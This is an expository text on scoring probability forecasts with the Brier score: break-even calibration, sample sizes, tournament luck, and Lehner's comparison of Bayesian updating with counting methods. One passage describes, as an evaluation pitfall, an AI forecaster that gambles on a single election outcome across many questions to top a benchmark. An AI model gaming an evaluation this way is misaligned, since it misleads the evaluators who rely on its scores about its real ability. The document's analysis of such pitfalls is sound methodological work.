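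## How good must reports be to beat one half?

Compared with one half, a report of 0.9 lowers the squared error by 0.24 if right but raises it by 0.56 if wrong, so one mistake cancels the gains from more than two correct answers. Someone who is this confident on every question must be right more than 70% of the time to beat one half.

How much more depends on their confidence. Suppose a reporter always gives a probability of c, above one half, to the side they think likelier, and that they pick the right side on a share a of the questions. Their Brier score is

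a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − a(2c − 1)

This is below 0.25 when a(2c − 1) is greater than c² − 0.25. Since c² − 0.25 equals (c − 0.5)(c + 0.5), and 2c − 1 equals 2(c − 0.5), dividing both sides by c − 0.5 leaves

a > (c + 0.5)/2

The reporter has to be right more often than the midpoint between c and one half:

| Confidence | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Share right needed to beat 0.25 | Score if calibrated |
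|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.11 | more than 55% | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.24 | more than 60% | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.39 | more than 65% | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 | more than 70% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | more than 75% | 0 |

A person can be quite overconfident and still beat the constant one-half answer, which always scores 0.25. Someone who says 90 percent and is right 75 percent of the time scores 0.21. Being right 70 percent of the time is a good result on hard questions, but someone who does so while saying 90 percent scores 0.25, the same as the baseline. They would score 0.21 by saying 70 percent.

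### Slope and correlation

Most reporters are more confident about some questions than others, so they need a more general rule. We can plot the frequency of yes against the reported probability and draw the best-fitting straight line. Its slope is 1 if the frequency rises by ten points, on average, for every ten-point rise in the report, one half if it rises by only five, and 0 if the reports are uninformative.

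The break-even slope turns out to be one half. Mincer and Zarnowitz showed in 1969, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) recounts, that squared error has three parts, which come from a wrong average, a wrong slope and the scatter that remains. For yes-or-no questions with base rate b, slope β and reports with variance s², the parts are

Brier score = (mean report − b)² + (1 − β)²s² + [b(1 − b) − β²s²]

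The term β²s² is the amount of uncertainty that the reports remove, and (1 − β)²s² is the penalty for exaggerating or understating the differences between questions. If the mean report equals the base rate, the first part, which is the penalty for the wrong average, is zero. The reports then beat the base-rate answer when β² is greater than (1 − β)², which means when β is above one half. If there are as many yeses as noes, the base-rate answer is the constant one-half answer. If the mean report is one half, reports with a slope β above one half beat 0.25 whatever the base rate, because the penalty for the wrong average equals the difference between 0.25 and b(1 − b).

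The rule can also be stated in terms of correlation. The slope is the correlation between reports and outcomes, multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcomes and divided by the standard deviation of the reports. Balanced outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the slope exceeds one half exactly when the correlation exceeds the standard deviation of the reports.

This agrees with the midpoint rule. If half the reports are c and half are 1 − c, their standard deviation is c − 0.5. If a share a of the reports are on the correct side of one half, their correlation with the outcomes is 2a − 1. Requiring 2a − 1 to exceed c − 0.5 again gives a > (c + 0.5)/2. For example, reports of 0.1 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.4, and being right 70 percent of the time gives a correlation that is also 0.4.

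For reports of 0 and 1 the correlation has to exceed 0.5, which corresponds to being right 75 percent of the time. The World Meteorological Organization gives the same threshold for quantities such as temperature in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*. Forecasts that vary as much as the weather itself, and have the right average, need a correlation above about 0.5 to beat the long-run average. The threshold follows from a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988. It concerns the *skill score*, which is the proportional improvement on a baseline, or 1 minus the procedure's score divided by the baseline's. With the base-rate answer as the baseline, Murphy's formula, which the climate software package climpred also uses, is

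skill = correlation² − (correlation − SD of reports/SD of outcomes)² − (error in the mean/SD of outcomes)²

where SD stands for standard deviation. Both subtracted terms are squares, so the skill can never exceed the squared correlation. A correlation of 0.4 can remove at most 16 percent of the baseline score, which takes 0.25 down to 0.21.

To get the full 16 percent, the reporter has to choose the right spread. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error* (Antonio, 2026) derives this spread as the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcomes. With balanced outcomes, this is half the break-even spread. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time should therefore report 0.3 and 0.7, halfway between a constant 0.5 and the 0.1 and 0.9 at which the advantage is gone. As their confidence rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1,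 their scores are 0.25, 0.22, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.30.

Antonio regards this preference for modest spread as a problem in weather maps. A map that shows a realistic patch of heavy rain slightly in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it shows rain that didn't fall and again where it misses rain that did. A blurred map with light rain everywhere can score better, even though real weather never looks like that. The objection is much weaker for probability reports, because a report near the base rate is the honest answer when one knows little.

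In some fields a correlation of 0.5 is out of reach. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026), in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, ran the AI weather model GenCast forward from November to February. Its forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure difference that strongly affects European winters, had a correlation of 0.27 with the observations, which is not statistically significant over some 30 winters. When the researchers supplied the actual sea temperatures, the correlation rose to 0.43. At either correlation, forecasts that varied as much as the real pressure difference would have a higher mean squared error than always forecasting the long-run average, but forecasts that varied less could have a lower one.

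Seasonal forecasters have also graded probabilities by their slope. *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts* (Weisheimer and Palmer, 2014) examined thirty years of retrospective forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For each of 21 land regions, the forecasts gave the probability that a season would be among the coldest, warmest, driest or wettest third. The base rate was therefore one third, and a slope above one half meant beating someone who always said one third. Weisheimer and Palmer called forecasts "still very useful" if the whole uncertainty range of the slope was at least 0.5 but did not reach 1. Temperature forecasts fell into this class more often than into any other. Rainfall forecasts were most often only "marginally useful", a class for slopes that were clearly positive but did not meet the stricter standard. For dry summers in northern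 Europe the slope was negative, and they called those forecasts "dangerously useless".

If the slope is 0.3, for example, the forecasts contain information but score worse than always reporting the base rate. Recalibration can recover that information if there are enough past cases to estimate the slope.

### What calibration earns

For a calibrated reporter the slope is 1 and the mean report equals the base rate, so two of the three parts simplify and the score becomes

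b(1 − b) − s²

A calibrated reporter thus beats the base-rate answer by exactly the variance of their reports. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) gives the general version, in which resolution is the variance of the frequency of yes across different reports. Under perfect calibration, those frequencies equal the reports. Hoessly's faultless reports were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance was 1/12, and they typically scored 0.25 − 1/12, or about 0.167.

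Modest knowledge improves the score only slightly. Suppose a person divides a balanced set of questions into those with a 60 percent chance and those with a 40 percent chance, and is exactly right about both groups. Their reports have a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, so they score 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. Because the distance from one half is squared, knowing a little about every question helps no more here than knowing the answer to one question in 25 for certain and saying one half to the other 24, which also scores 0.24.

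A calibrated forecaster who gives the same probability every time scores no better than the base-rate answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0099. Another gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, one of whom wins, and half a percent to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since one in five of the favorites won rather than one in ten, but gets a better score of 0.0085 and would have been more useful to anyone following the election.

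The variance formula also explains why forecasters who compete on their average score may prefer to skip some questions. A calibrated answer to a question with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25 but can easily be above the forecaster's own average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that someone with an average of 0.21 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, even if they know that probability exactly. If entrants may choose their questions, a score of 0.15 may mean only that they chose easy ones. Treating a skipped question as an answer of one half, which scores 0.25, would remove the incentive to skip, because an honest answer never has a worse expected score than that.

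### How many questions it takes

A small advantage is also hard to detect. The reporter who is calibrated at 60/40 gains 0.09 on 60 percent of the questions and loses 0.11 on the other 40 percent. The average gain is 0.01, but the standard deviation of the gain on a single question is 0.098, nearly ten times as large. Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average gain, called its *standard error*, is 0.098/√n.

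By convention, researchers take a result seriously if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference. For a reporter calibrated at c, the gain on one question has an average of (c − 0.5)² and a standard deviation of (2c − 1)√(c(1 − c)). The expected gain therefore reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n = 1.96² × 4c(1 − c)/(c − 0.5)²

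| Calibrated at | Expected gain | Standard deviation per question | Questions for 1.96 standard errors | Questions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 1,522 | 3,109 |
| 60/40 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 369 | 754 |
| 70/30 | 0.04 | 0.183 | 81 | 165 |
| 80/20 | 0.09 | 0.240 | 28 | 56 |

A test planned around the fourth column would have too few questions. With 369 questions, the 60/40 reporter's *expected* gain is at the threshold, so the actual gain will fall short about half the time and the test will miss a real edge. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the expected gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly twice as many questions. The figures for small sets are approximate because the average of a few dozen gains doesn't follow a bell curve very closely.

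Many tests are much smaller than this. With 100 questions, the 60/40 reporter breaks even by getting 55 right. They have about a 13 percent chance of getting fewer and so scoring worse than one half, despite knowing something about every question. Somebody who knows nothing and reports 0.6 or 0.4 by coin toss has about a 14 percent chance of getting more than 55 right and beating one half. One tournament that GPT-4 entered had 23 questions. With that many, a reporter would need to be calibrated at about 82/18 for the expected gain to reach 1.96 standard errors.

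MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, works through a similar case in which the true probability is one half. One forecaster says one half, and the other is off by 0.1. The error adds 0.01 to the expected score, while the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The worse forecaster therefore has a 16 percent chance of winning after 100 questions and a 2 percent chance after 400. MacKay calls the one who says one half "a forecaster for whom there is no such thing as luck", since only the other forecaster's score depends on the outcomes.

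MacKay also gives a bound that does not require knowing the true probabilities. If two forecasters' reports have a root-mean-square difference of δ, the difference between their scores over n independent questions has a standard error of at most δ/√n. For a comparison with the constant one-half answer, δ is the root-mean-square distance of the forecaster's reports from one half. If that distance is 0.3, the standard error over 100 questions is at most 0.03, so a score below about 0.19 would be convincing evidence that the forecaster beats one half, but a score of 0.22 would not.

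For rare events, where the base-rate answer is the baseline that matters, it also takes many forecasts to establish any skill. *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score and Brier Skill Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) found in simulations that a few hundred were needed.

### Questions that share a cause

All of these numbers assume that the questions are independent, and questions about the same country in the same year usually aren't. If the gains on any two questions have a correlation of q, then n questions determine the average gain only as precisely as

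n/(1 + (n − 1)q)

independent ones. Even a tiny correlation matters when every pair of questions has it. With q = 0.01, 400 questions are worth about 80. No number of questions is ever worth more than 100, so the 60/40 reporter's edge would stay hidden however long the list became.

Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose that in September 2024 an AI system must forecast political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two, weighted by each party's chance of winning. A forecaster who only wants to rank first can instead answer every question as if one party were certain to win. The answers as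 a group then score better if that party wins and worse if it loses.

They reduce the problem to coins. Somebody tosses a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a one-third chance. Before anyone has seen a flip, the probability of heads on each is one half. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, but squared error produces the same ranking over a long series of flips:

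| Report on every flip | Score if the hidden coin is heads | Score if it is tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

One half is the correct report here and has the best average score, yet it comes second every time, because one of the two gamblers beats it whichever way the hidden coin falls. An ordinary significance test, which treats the flips as independent, would be badly misleading. Over 1,000 flips, it would put the winning gambler's gain of 0.028 at more than five standard errors, although the gambler only guessed a single coin toss. The correlation between any two flips is 1/9, so by the formula above, 1,000 flips carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

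People do gamble in this way. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who "tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". They are unsure whether language models do anything similar. A model would not have to do it on purpose. If a benchmark ranks many models that lean different ways on the election, the top model is likely to be one that leaned the right way, and its score will overstate its ability.

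Adding more questions about 2025 does little to solve this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, moving both the forecast dates and the event dates, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one test. A forecaster who gambles is unlikely to be lucky in every test.

### The best of many entrants

With enough entrants, a contestant can also win by luck when the questions are independent. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) describes a tournament of 100 questions that are all fair coin tosses. A perfect forecaster answers one half throughout and scores exactly 0.25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 0.26 and around a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 300 people enter, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 0.3, Aldous estimates that the winning score will be about 0.23, and would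 not be surprised if the winner were only the 100th or 200th best forecaster. A contestant who reached 0.23 with reports of 0.4 and 0.6 would have 65 right answers and a gain over one half of about 2.1 standard errors, which passes the usual test if that contestant is considered alone.

His main simulations used a more realistic tournament, in which the true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. In a contest between two people, a forecaster whose typical error was 0.1 beat one whose typical error was 0.15 in 78 percent of cases. But with 300 contestants, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate forecasters never won. The top few make almost the same reports and get almost the same score, so together they have only about one chance to be lucky. The less accurate forecasters' reports differ more from one another, and some happen to err towards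 what actually occurs.

The result depends on the field including nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made the best contestants less accurate, with typical errors starting at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, the better ones became more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. His model also assumes that contestants err independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, as he acknowledges, which leaves fewer distinct guesses that could win by luck.

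MacKay won the first of the football prediction tournaments run by the University of York's mathematics department, which covered the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup. Each match had three possible results, and giving each a probability of one third scores 0.333 on York's scale. MacKay scored 0.298 and finished 0.002 ahead of the next entrant, who had copied bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so MacKay attributes the win to luck. About half of the top 15 to 20 entrants did worse than they would have by always answering one third.

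Prizes make this worse, because a prize for first place can reward entrants for reporting probabilities they don't believe, even if the organisers rank them by a proper score. Near the end, entrants who are slightly behind do best by exaggerating, while the leader benefits from being cautious. When MacKay was ahead with a few matches left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated.

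An organiser can test whether the winner really beats one half by raising the threshold to allow for the number of entrants. With 300 entrants, the standard correction raises it from 1.96 to about 3.8 standard errors, and the 60/40 reporter would need about 1,360 questions, not 369, for the expected gain to reach it. Testing the winner on a fresh set of questions usually takes fewer questions, because selecting the best of 300 entrants doesn't inflate the second score.

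## Why did Bayesian updating score worse than "I don't know"?

No procedure has a better expected Brier score than Bayes' rule when the rule's inputs are correct. In 1990 Paul Lehner of George Mason University added more and more random error to the inputs of five procedures, including Bayes' rule. With enough error, Bayes' rule scored worse than 0.25, which is the score for always saying "I don't know" by answering one-half. With still more error, it scored worse than picking probabilities at random, which scores 0.33.

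Lehner was studying the problem of "garbage in, garbage out". Many decision makers avoided formal models of uncertainty because the models relied on subjective estimates, and he wanted to know how fast different procedures deteriorate as the estimates get worse. In an earlier paper, *Inference Policies* (2013; first released in 1989), he had argued that the best procedure depends on the problems it has to handle and need not be Bayesian. He made an exception for systems that must state a single probability and should minimize error. He wrote that "it is hard to imagine how a non-Bayesian system could be appropriate" in that case, but the simulation gave him an example of one.

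The earlier paper also compares informed reports with one half. Suppose a system knows that one claim has a probability of 0.8 and another a probability of 0.6. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected squared error of 0.20 per claim, while reporting one half for both gives 0.25. But Lehner could guarantee exact calibration over all statements only for reports of one half, because whenever a statement gets one half, so does its negation, and exactly one of the two is true.

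### The simulation

Each case has one hypothesis, which is true or false, and four pieces of evidence, A to D, each of which is present or absent. A computer drew the true probabilities at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each case has 31 of these probabilities: one for the hypothesis, two for A (one if the hypothesis is true and one if it is false), four for B (one for each combination of the hypothesis and A), eight for C and sixteen for D. The pieces of evidence can therefore interact in any way. For example, B might support the hypothesis when A is present and count against it when A is absent.

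The computer then replaced each of the 31 numbers with a random one from a window centered on the true value and cut off at 0 and 1. Lehner calls the width of this window the *error range*. At a range of 0.4, a true probability of 0.5 becomes a number between 0.3 and 0.7. At a range of 1.0, a true 0.5 can become anything from 0 to 1 and a true 0.9 anything from 0.4 to 1, and the average input is off by about 0.22. At a range of 2.0, the window always covers the whole scale, so the inputs don't depend on the true values.

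Lehner ran 1,000 cases at each of eleven error ranges. Since he knew the true probabilities, he could calculate each procedure's expected score over all sixteen combinations of evidence instead of drawing outcomes at random.

### Five ways to combine the same evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule multiplies them:

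odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for A × ratio for B × ratio for C × ratio for D

Lehner's "Proper Bayes", or full Bayes, updates using all the interactions among the pieces of evidence, so the ratio for D, for instance, depends on what A, B and C turned out to be. Naive Bayes treats the pieces of evidence as independent of one another given whether the hypothesis is true, so it uses a single ratio for D whatever the others were. A third procedure, which could be called trimmed naive Bayes, works the same way but ignores any piece of evidence whose ratio lies between 2/3 and 3/2.

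The other two procedures count considerations. The simple count starts from 0.5 and moves by 0.1 for the initial probability and for each piece of evidence. The strong-evidence count does the same, but it includes the initial probability only if it is above 0.7 or below 0.3, and a piece of evidence only if its ratio is above 3/2 or below 2/3.

Suppose that the initial probability of the hypothesis is 0.6, which means odds of 1.5, and that the observed evidence has these probabilities:

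| Evidence | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |

If the pieces of evidence really are independent given the hypothesis, the five procedures report the following:

| Procedure | Calculation | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | odds of 1.5 × 2 × 1/2 × 3 × 1.25 = 5.63 | 0.85 |
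| Naive Bayes | the same | 0.85 |
| Trimmed naive Bayes | odds of 1.5 × 2 × 1/2 × 3 = 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Simple count | four for, one against | 0.80 |
| Strong-evidence count | two for, one against | 0.60 |

Naive Bayes double-counts evidence that overlaps. If C were present exactly when A is, it would add nothing once A was known, so full Bayes would give it a ratio of 1 and report 0.65. Naive Bayes would multiply by A's ratio of 2 a second time and report 0.79. Because naive Bayes tends to be overconfident in this way, *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) describes a naive Bayes model with a final recalibration step.

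Psychologists had good evidence that counting is a serious rival, even though it may look crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes used a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. Giving all three equal weight produced a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings. The correlation was 0.38 in cross-validation for weights fitted to the data, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments, although Dawes could make that last comparison for only 23 of the students. He concluded that experts are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it. Fitted weights are also unreliable unless there are many cases per predictor, because they contain estimation error that equal weights avoid. Lehner's simulation tests whether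 the same robustness carries over to probabilities.

### The scores

| Error range | Full Bayes | Naive Bayes | Trimmed naive Bayes | Simple count | Strong-evidence count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.166 |
| 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 0.172 |
| 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.199 |
| 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.226 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| 1.2 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.259 | 0.239 |
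| 1.4 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.253 |
| 1.6 | 0.345 | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| 2.0 | 0.387 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.296 | 0.276 |

Full Bayes has the best score in every row up to an error range of 1.0. Its score then rises so steeply that it is the worst of the five from 1.4 on.

In Lehner's table, four of the five procedures pass 0.25 between 1.0 and 1.2, and the results don't support his statement that full Bayes passes it first. Linear interpolation between the rows puts trimmed naive Bayes first, at a range of 1.11, followed by naive Bayes at 1.12, the simple count at 1.14 and full Bayes at 1.15. The strong-evidence count doesn't pass 0.25 until 1.36. The differences among the first four are too small to take seriously. Even the lowest achievable score for each set of cases, which errors in the inputs can't affect, varies between 0.083 and 0.088 because each row uses new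 random cases. Full Bayes is the first to pass the other threshold, 0.33, at a range of about 1.54.

Someone who knew the initial probability exactly and ignored all the evidence would have an expected score of 0.167, the same as Hoessly's faultless reports. Even with perfect inputs, the two counts score about the same, at 0.171 and 0.166, because they give the initial probability at most one vote, and the resulting loss cancels their gain from the evidence. At an error range of 1.2, someone who reported the *erroneous* initial probability and ignored the evidence would have an expected score of 0.262. Full Bayes scored 0.264, so by this measure it gained nothing from the four pieces of evidence.

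In the last row every report is uninformative, so the score should be 0.25 plus the variance of the reports, as it was for the simple count. Full Bayes scored 0.387, which implies a variance of 0.137, or a standard deviation of about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for the coin flipper. If all the inputs are independent random numbers from 0 to 1, Bayes' rule produces reports with a variance of 0.141, which would give a score of 0.391, close to the actual 0.387.

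The same reasoning explains the order of the other procedures in that row. The strong-evidence count scores 0.276, as would about 2.6 random votes per case, because the other considerations are too weak to count. Naive Bayes scores lower than full Bayes because its inputs are less extreme. Its figure for D averages over the eight combinations of A, B and C, which cancels some of the errors.

### Multiplying and counting

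Bayesian updating multiplies ratios, so a single bad input can dominate the result. In the worked example, B has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the input is 0.01 instead, which can happen at any error range of about 0.6 or more. The ratio for B falls from 1/2 to 1/60, the odds fall from 5.63 to 0.19, and the report falls from 0.85 to 0.16. If 0.85 is the right probability, the expected score rises from 0.13 to 0.61. The simple count still reports 0.8, because B was already a vote against the hypothesis.

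In logarithmic form, Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of each ratio to the logarithm of the odds. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013; first appeared in 1996) used this form to explain how noise affects the result. The errors in the terms add up, so with many pieces of evidence the log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. When the curve is wide, the corresponding probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, because all odds above 9 to 1 have to fit between 0.9 and 1. With random inputs, about half of full Bayes' reports in Lehner's setup should be below 0.1 or above 0.9. Five random votes give a report that extreme only if they all agree, which happens one time in sixteen.

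Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Reasoning under Uncertainty*, first released in 1991, recorded where the reports actually fell. They ran a similar simulation, with either four or seven pieces of evidence. The table gives the distribution of reports with four pieces when the hypothesis is true. The count in the last two columns takes interactions between pieces of evidence into account, as full Bayes does:

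| Report | Full Bayes, no error | Full Bayes, range 1.2 | Count, no error | Count, range 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | 6.8% | 15.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.11 to 0.33 | 9.8% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 11.1% |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 16.5% | 20.1% | 54.7% | 61.1% |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | 20.2% | 19.7% | 29.5% | 20.9% |
| Above 0.89 | 46.7% | 29.8% | 10.1% | 5.0% |

The full-Bayes distribution is U-shaped. When the scale is divided more finely, reports near 0, which are badly wrong here, were more common than reports near one half even without error. Error in the inputs more than doubled the share of reports near 0 but hardly increased the share in the middle, so full Bayes still strongly favored one side, but more often the wrong one. The count's distribution has a single peak near the middle, and error moved it only a little.

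To test whether multiplication was responsible, Lehner and Sadigh kept all the inputs between 0.05 and 0.95, which rules out the most extreme ratios. Without error, the lower arm of the U disappeared. At an error range of 1.2 it came back, but with 11.6 percent of reports below 0.11 instead of 15.1 percent. Very small inputs therefore explain part of the result, but even moderate ratios multiply into extreme odds when several are wrong in the same direction.

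These percentages show how often reports fall in each range when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, not how often the reports are right. Without error, reports above 0.89 are about seven times as common when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, whereas calibrated reports of that size should be right more than eight times as often as they are wrong. Lehner and Sadigh anticipated the objection that they had applied Bayes' rule incorrectly. The discrepancy arises because they gave every random set of probabilities equal weight, including sets in which the hypothesis is hardly ever true. If a hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true and the evidence is worthless, full Bayes correctly reports 0.01 every time. In the rare cases where the hypothesis is true, all of those reports fall in the bottom row.

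The same weighting probably explains why, with perfect inputs, an extreme report from the strong-evidence count distinguished true from false hypotheses better than one from full Bayes, with a ratio of about 10 rather than 7. This result puzzled them, and they wondered whether the evidence held information that Bayes' rule had failed to extract. But comparing true with false hypotheses in this way removes the initial probability, which full Bayes uses fully and the count mostly ignores. An extreme report from full Bayes may therefore come mainly from a lopsided initial probability, while one from the count has to come from the evidence.

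More evidence helped only the procedures that allowed for interactions. At an error range of 1.2, increasing the evidence from four pieces to seven raised full Bayes's rate of correct reports above 0.89 from 29.8 to 39.9 percent, and its rate of badly wrong reports from 15.1 to 15.9 percent. The extra evidence barely helped naive Bayes, whose rate of correct reports rose from 20.3 to 21.2 percent and whose rate of badly wrong ones rose from 13.1 to 13.8 percent.

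Lehner and Sadigh also tried procedures that jump to conclusions. These report certainty as soon as one piece of evidence is strong enough, unless another is equally strong on the other side, and otherwise report one half. Even with perfect inputs, raising the ratio required for evidence to count as strong enough from 1.5 to 2.5 increased the share of true hypotheses that such a procedure declared certainly false from 9.8 to 18.2 percent. The stricter standard also disqualified contrary evidence that would have brought the report back to one half.

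Language models can also distinguish true hypotheses from false ones usefully and still score poorly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) found that leading models ranked biological hypotheses well above chance but didn't significantly beat 0.25, the score for always answering one-half. The models also revised their probabilities too far after each piece of evidence.

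### Noise in medical models

Lehner's cases are artificial, because real evidence doesn't interact at random and experts seldom give estimates as bad as those at an error range of 1.2. Henrion and colleagues added noise to three real *belief networks* for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. These networks connect diseases to symptoms and test results through conditional probabilities. Even very heavy noise worsened their performance only modestly.

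One reason is that the evidence in these networks was strong. With all the test results available, the noise-free networks gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.978, and it takes a lot of noise to overturn a conclusion that firm. The other reason is that the measure, the average probability assigned to the truth, is linear in the report, as absolute error is. In an example from Henrion and colleagues, a disease has a probability of 0.7. One system always reports 0.7, and another reports 1 in half the cases and 0.4 in the rest. Both give the truth an average probability of 0.58. Under squared error, the first scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.30, because the second system's reports have a variance of 0.09. The second system therefore does worse than the constant one-half answer, even though its reports average exactly the right probability. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged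 that their measure is not a proper score.

Oniśko and Druzdzel later showed that the measure can mislead in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024). When they added noise to a liver disease network with 70 variables and data from 699 patients, the average probability of the true diagnosis rose. They think this probably happened because each disease is rare and noise tends to raise its estimated probability. They then counted correct diagnoses in eight medical models and found that small amounts of noise made almost no difference, but larger amounts reduced accuracy.

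Noise that pushed the inputs towards 0 and 1 did the least damage in those tests, which seems to contradict Lehner's results. But the tests counted correct diagnoses, and that count depends only on which disease is ranked first. Exaggeration that leaves the order unchanged doesn't change that count, but it increases the squared error whenever the diagnosis is wrong.

### Two other measures

Lehner also graded his five procedures in two other ways. The first, *d′* ("d-prime"), comes from research on how well people and instruments detect signals. It is the difference between the average report when the hypothesis is true and the average when it is false, divided by the standard deviation of the reports. A value of 0 means the reports don't distinguish the two situations.

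The second measure concerns decisions. Lehner supposed that someone acts on a report above 0.65 or below 0.35 and waits if it lies in between. His *relative error* is the share of these decisive reports that point the wrong way. The three measures give different pictures of full Bayes and the strong-evidence count:

| Error range | Brier score: Bayes | Brier score: count | d′: Bayes | d′: count | Decisive reports wrong: Bayes | Decisive reports wrong: count |
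|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.166 | 2.32 | 1.56 | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.137 | 0.185 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.219 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 25.8% | 22.4% |
| 1.2 | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 33.7% | 32.8% |
| 1.6 | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 44.8% | 44.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.387 | 0.276 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 49.4% | 49.6% |

Full Bayes clearly has the best d′ of the five procedures until the inputs are almost pure noise. At an error range of 1.2, where its Brier score is worse than that of "I don't know", its average reports for true and false hypotheses are still 0.72 standard deviations apart. The constant one-half answer doesn't separate them at all. But d′ doesn't depend on how confident the reports are. Moving every report to a tenth of its distance from one half would leave d′ unchanged. Lehner saw this as a weakness, because people act on the size of a probability,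 not just on whether it is higher than another.

By relative error, the strong-evidence count is slightly safer than full Bayes over the middle of the range. Its reports are bunched around one half, so only a strong balance of evidence takes them past a threshold. About 40 percent of its reports were decisive, compared with about 85 percent for full Bayes. In 100 cases at an error range of 1.0, full Bayes would lead to roughly 63 right decisions and 22 wrong ones, and the count to 31 right and 9 wrong. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains, full Bayes has a net gain of 41 and the count 22. If a wrong decision loses three times as much, full Bayes makes a small loss and the count a small gain. Squared error applies the same three-to-one ratio of loss to gain to a report of 0 or 1.

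At an error range of 1.2, about 66 percent of full Bayes' decisive reports pointed the right way. By the midpoint rule, a reporter who is right that often scores worse than one half if their confidence exceeds about 0.83. In Lehner and Sadigh's distributions, more than half of the reports outside the middle third were within 0.11 of 0 or 1, which is a confidence of at least 0.89.

The count's small advantage in relative error depended on where its inputs came from. In the main simulation, Lehner derived them by averaging over the 31 noisy numbers, which cancels some of the error. He pointed out that nobody would collect 31 estimates and then use a method that needs far fewer, so he also ran a version in which each procedure got direct estimates of the quantities it used, all with the same amount of error. The two procedures were then almost level at small error ranges, and full Bayes did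 better at larger ones. At a range of 1.2, 32.6 percent of its decisive reports were wrong, compared with 34.5 percent for the count. The patterns for the other two measures were much as before.

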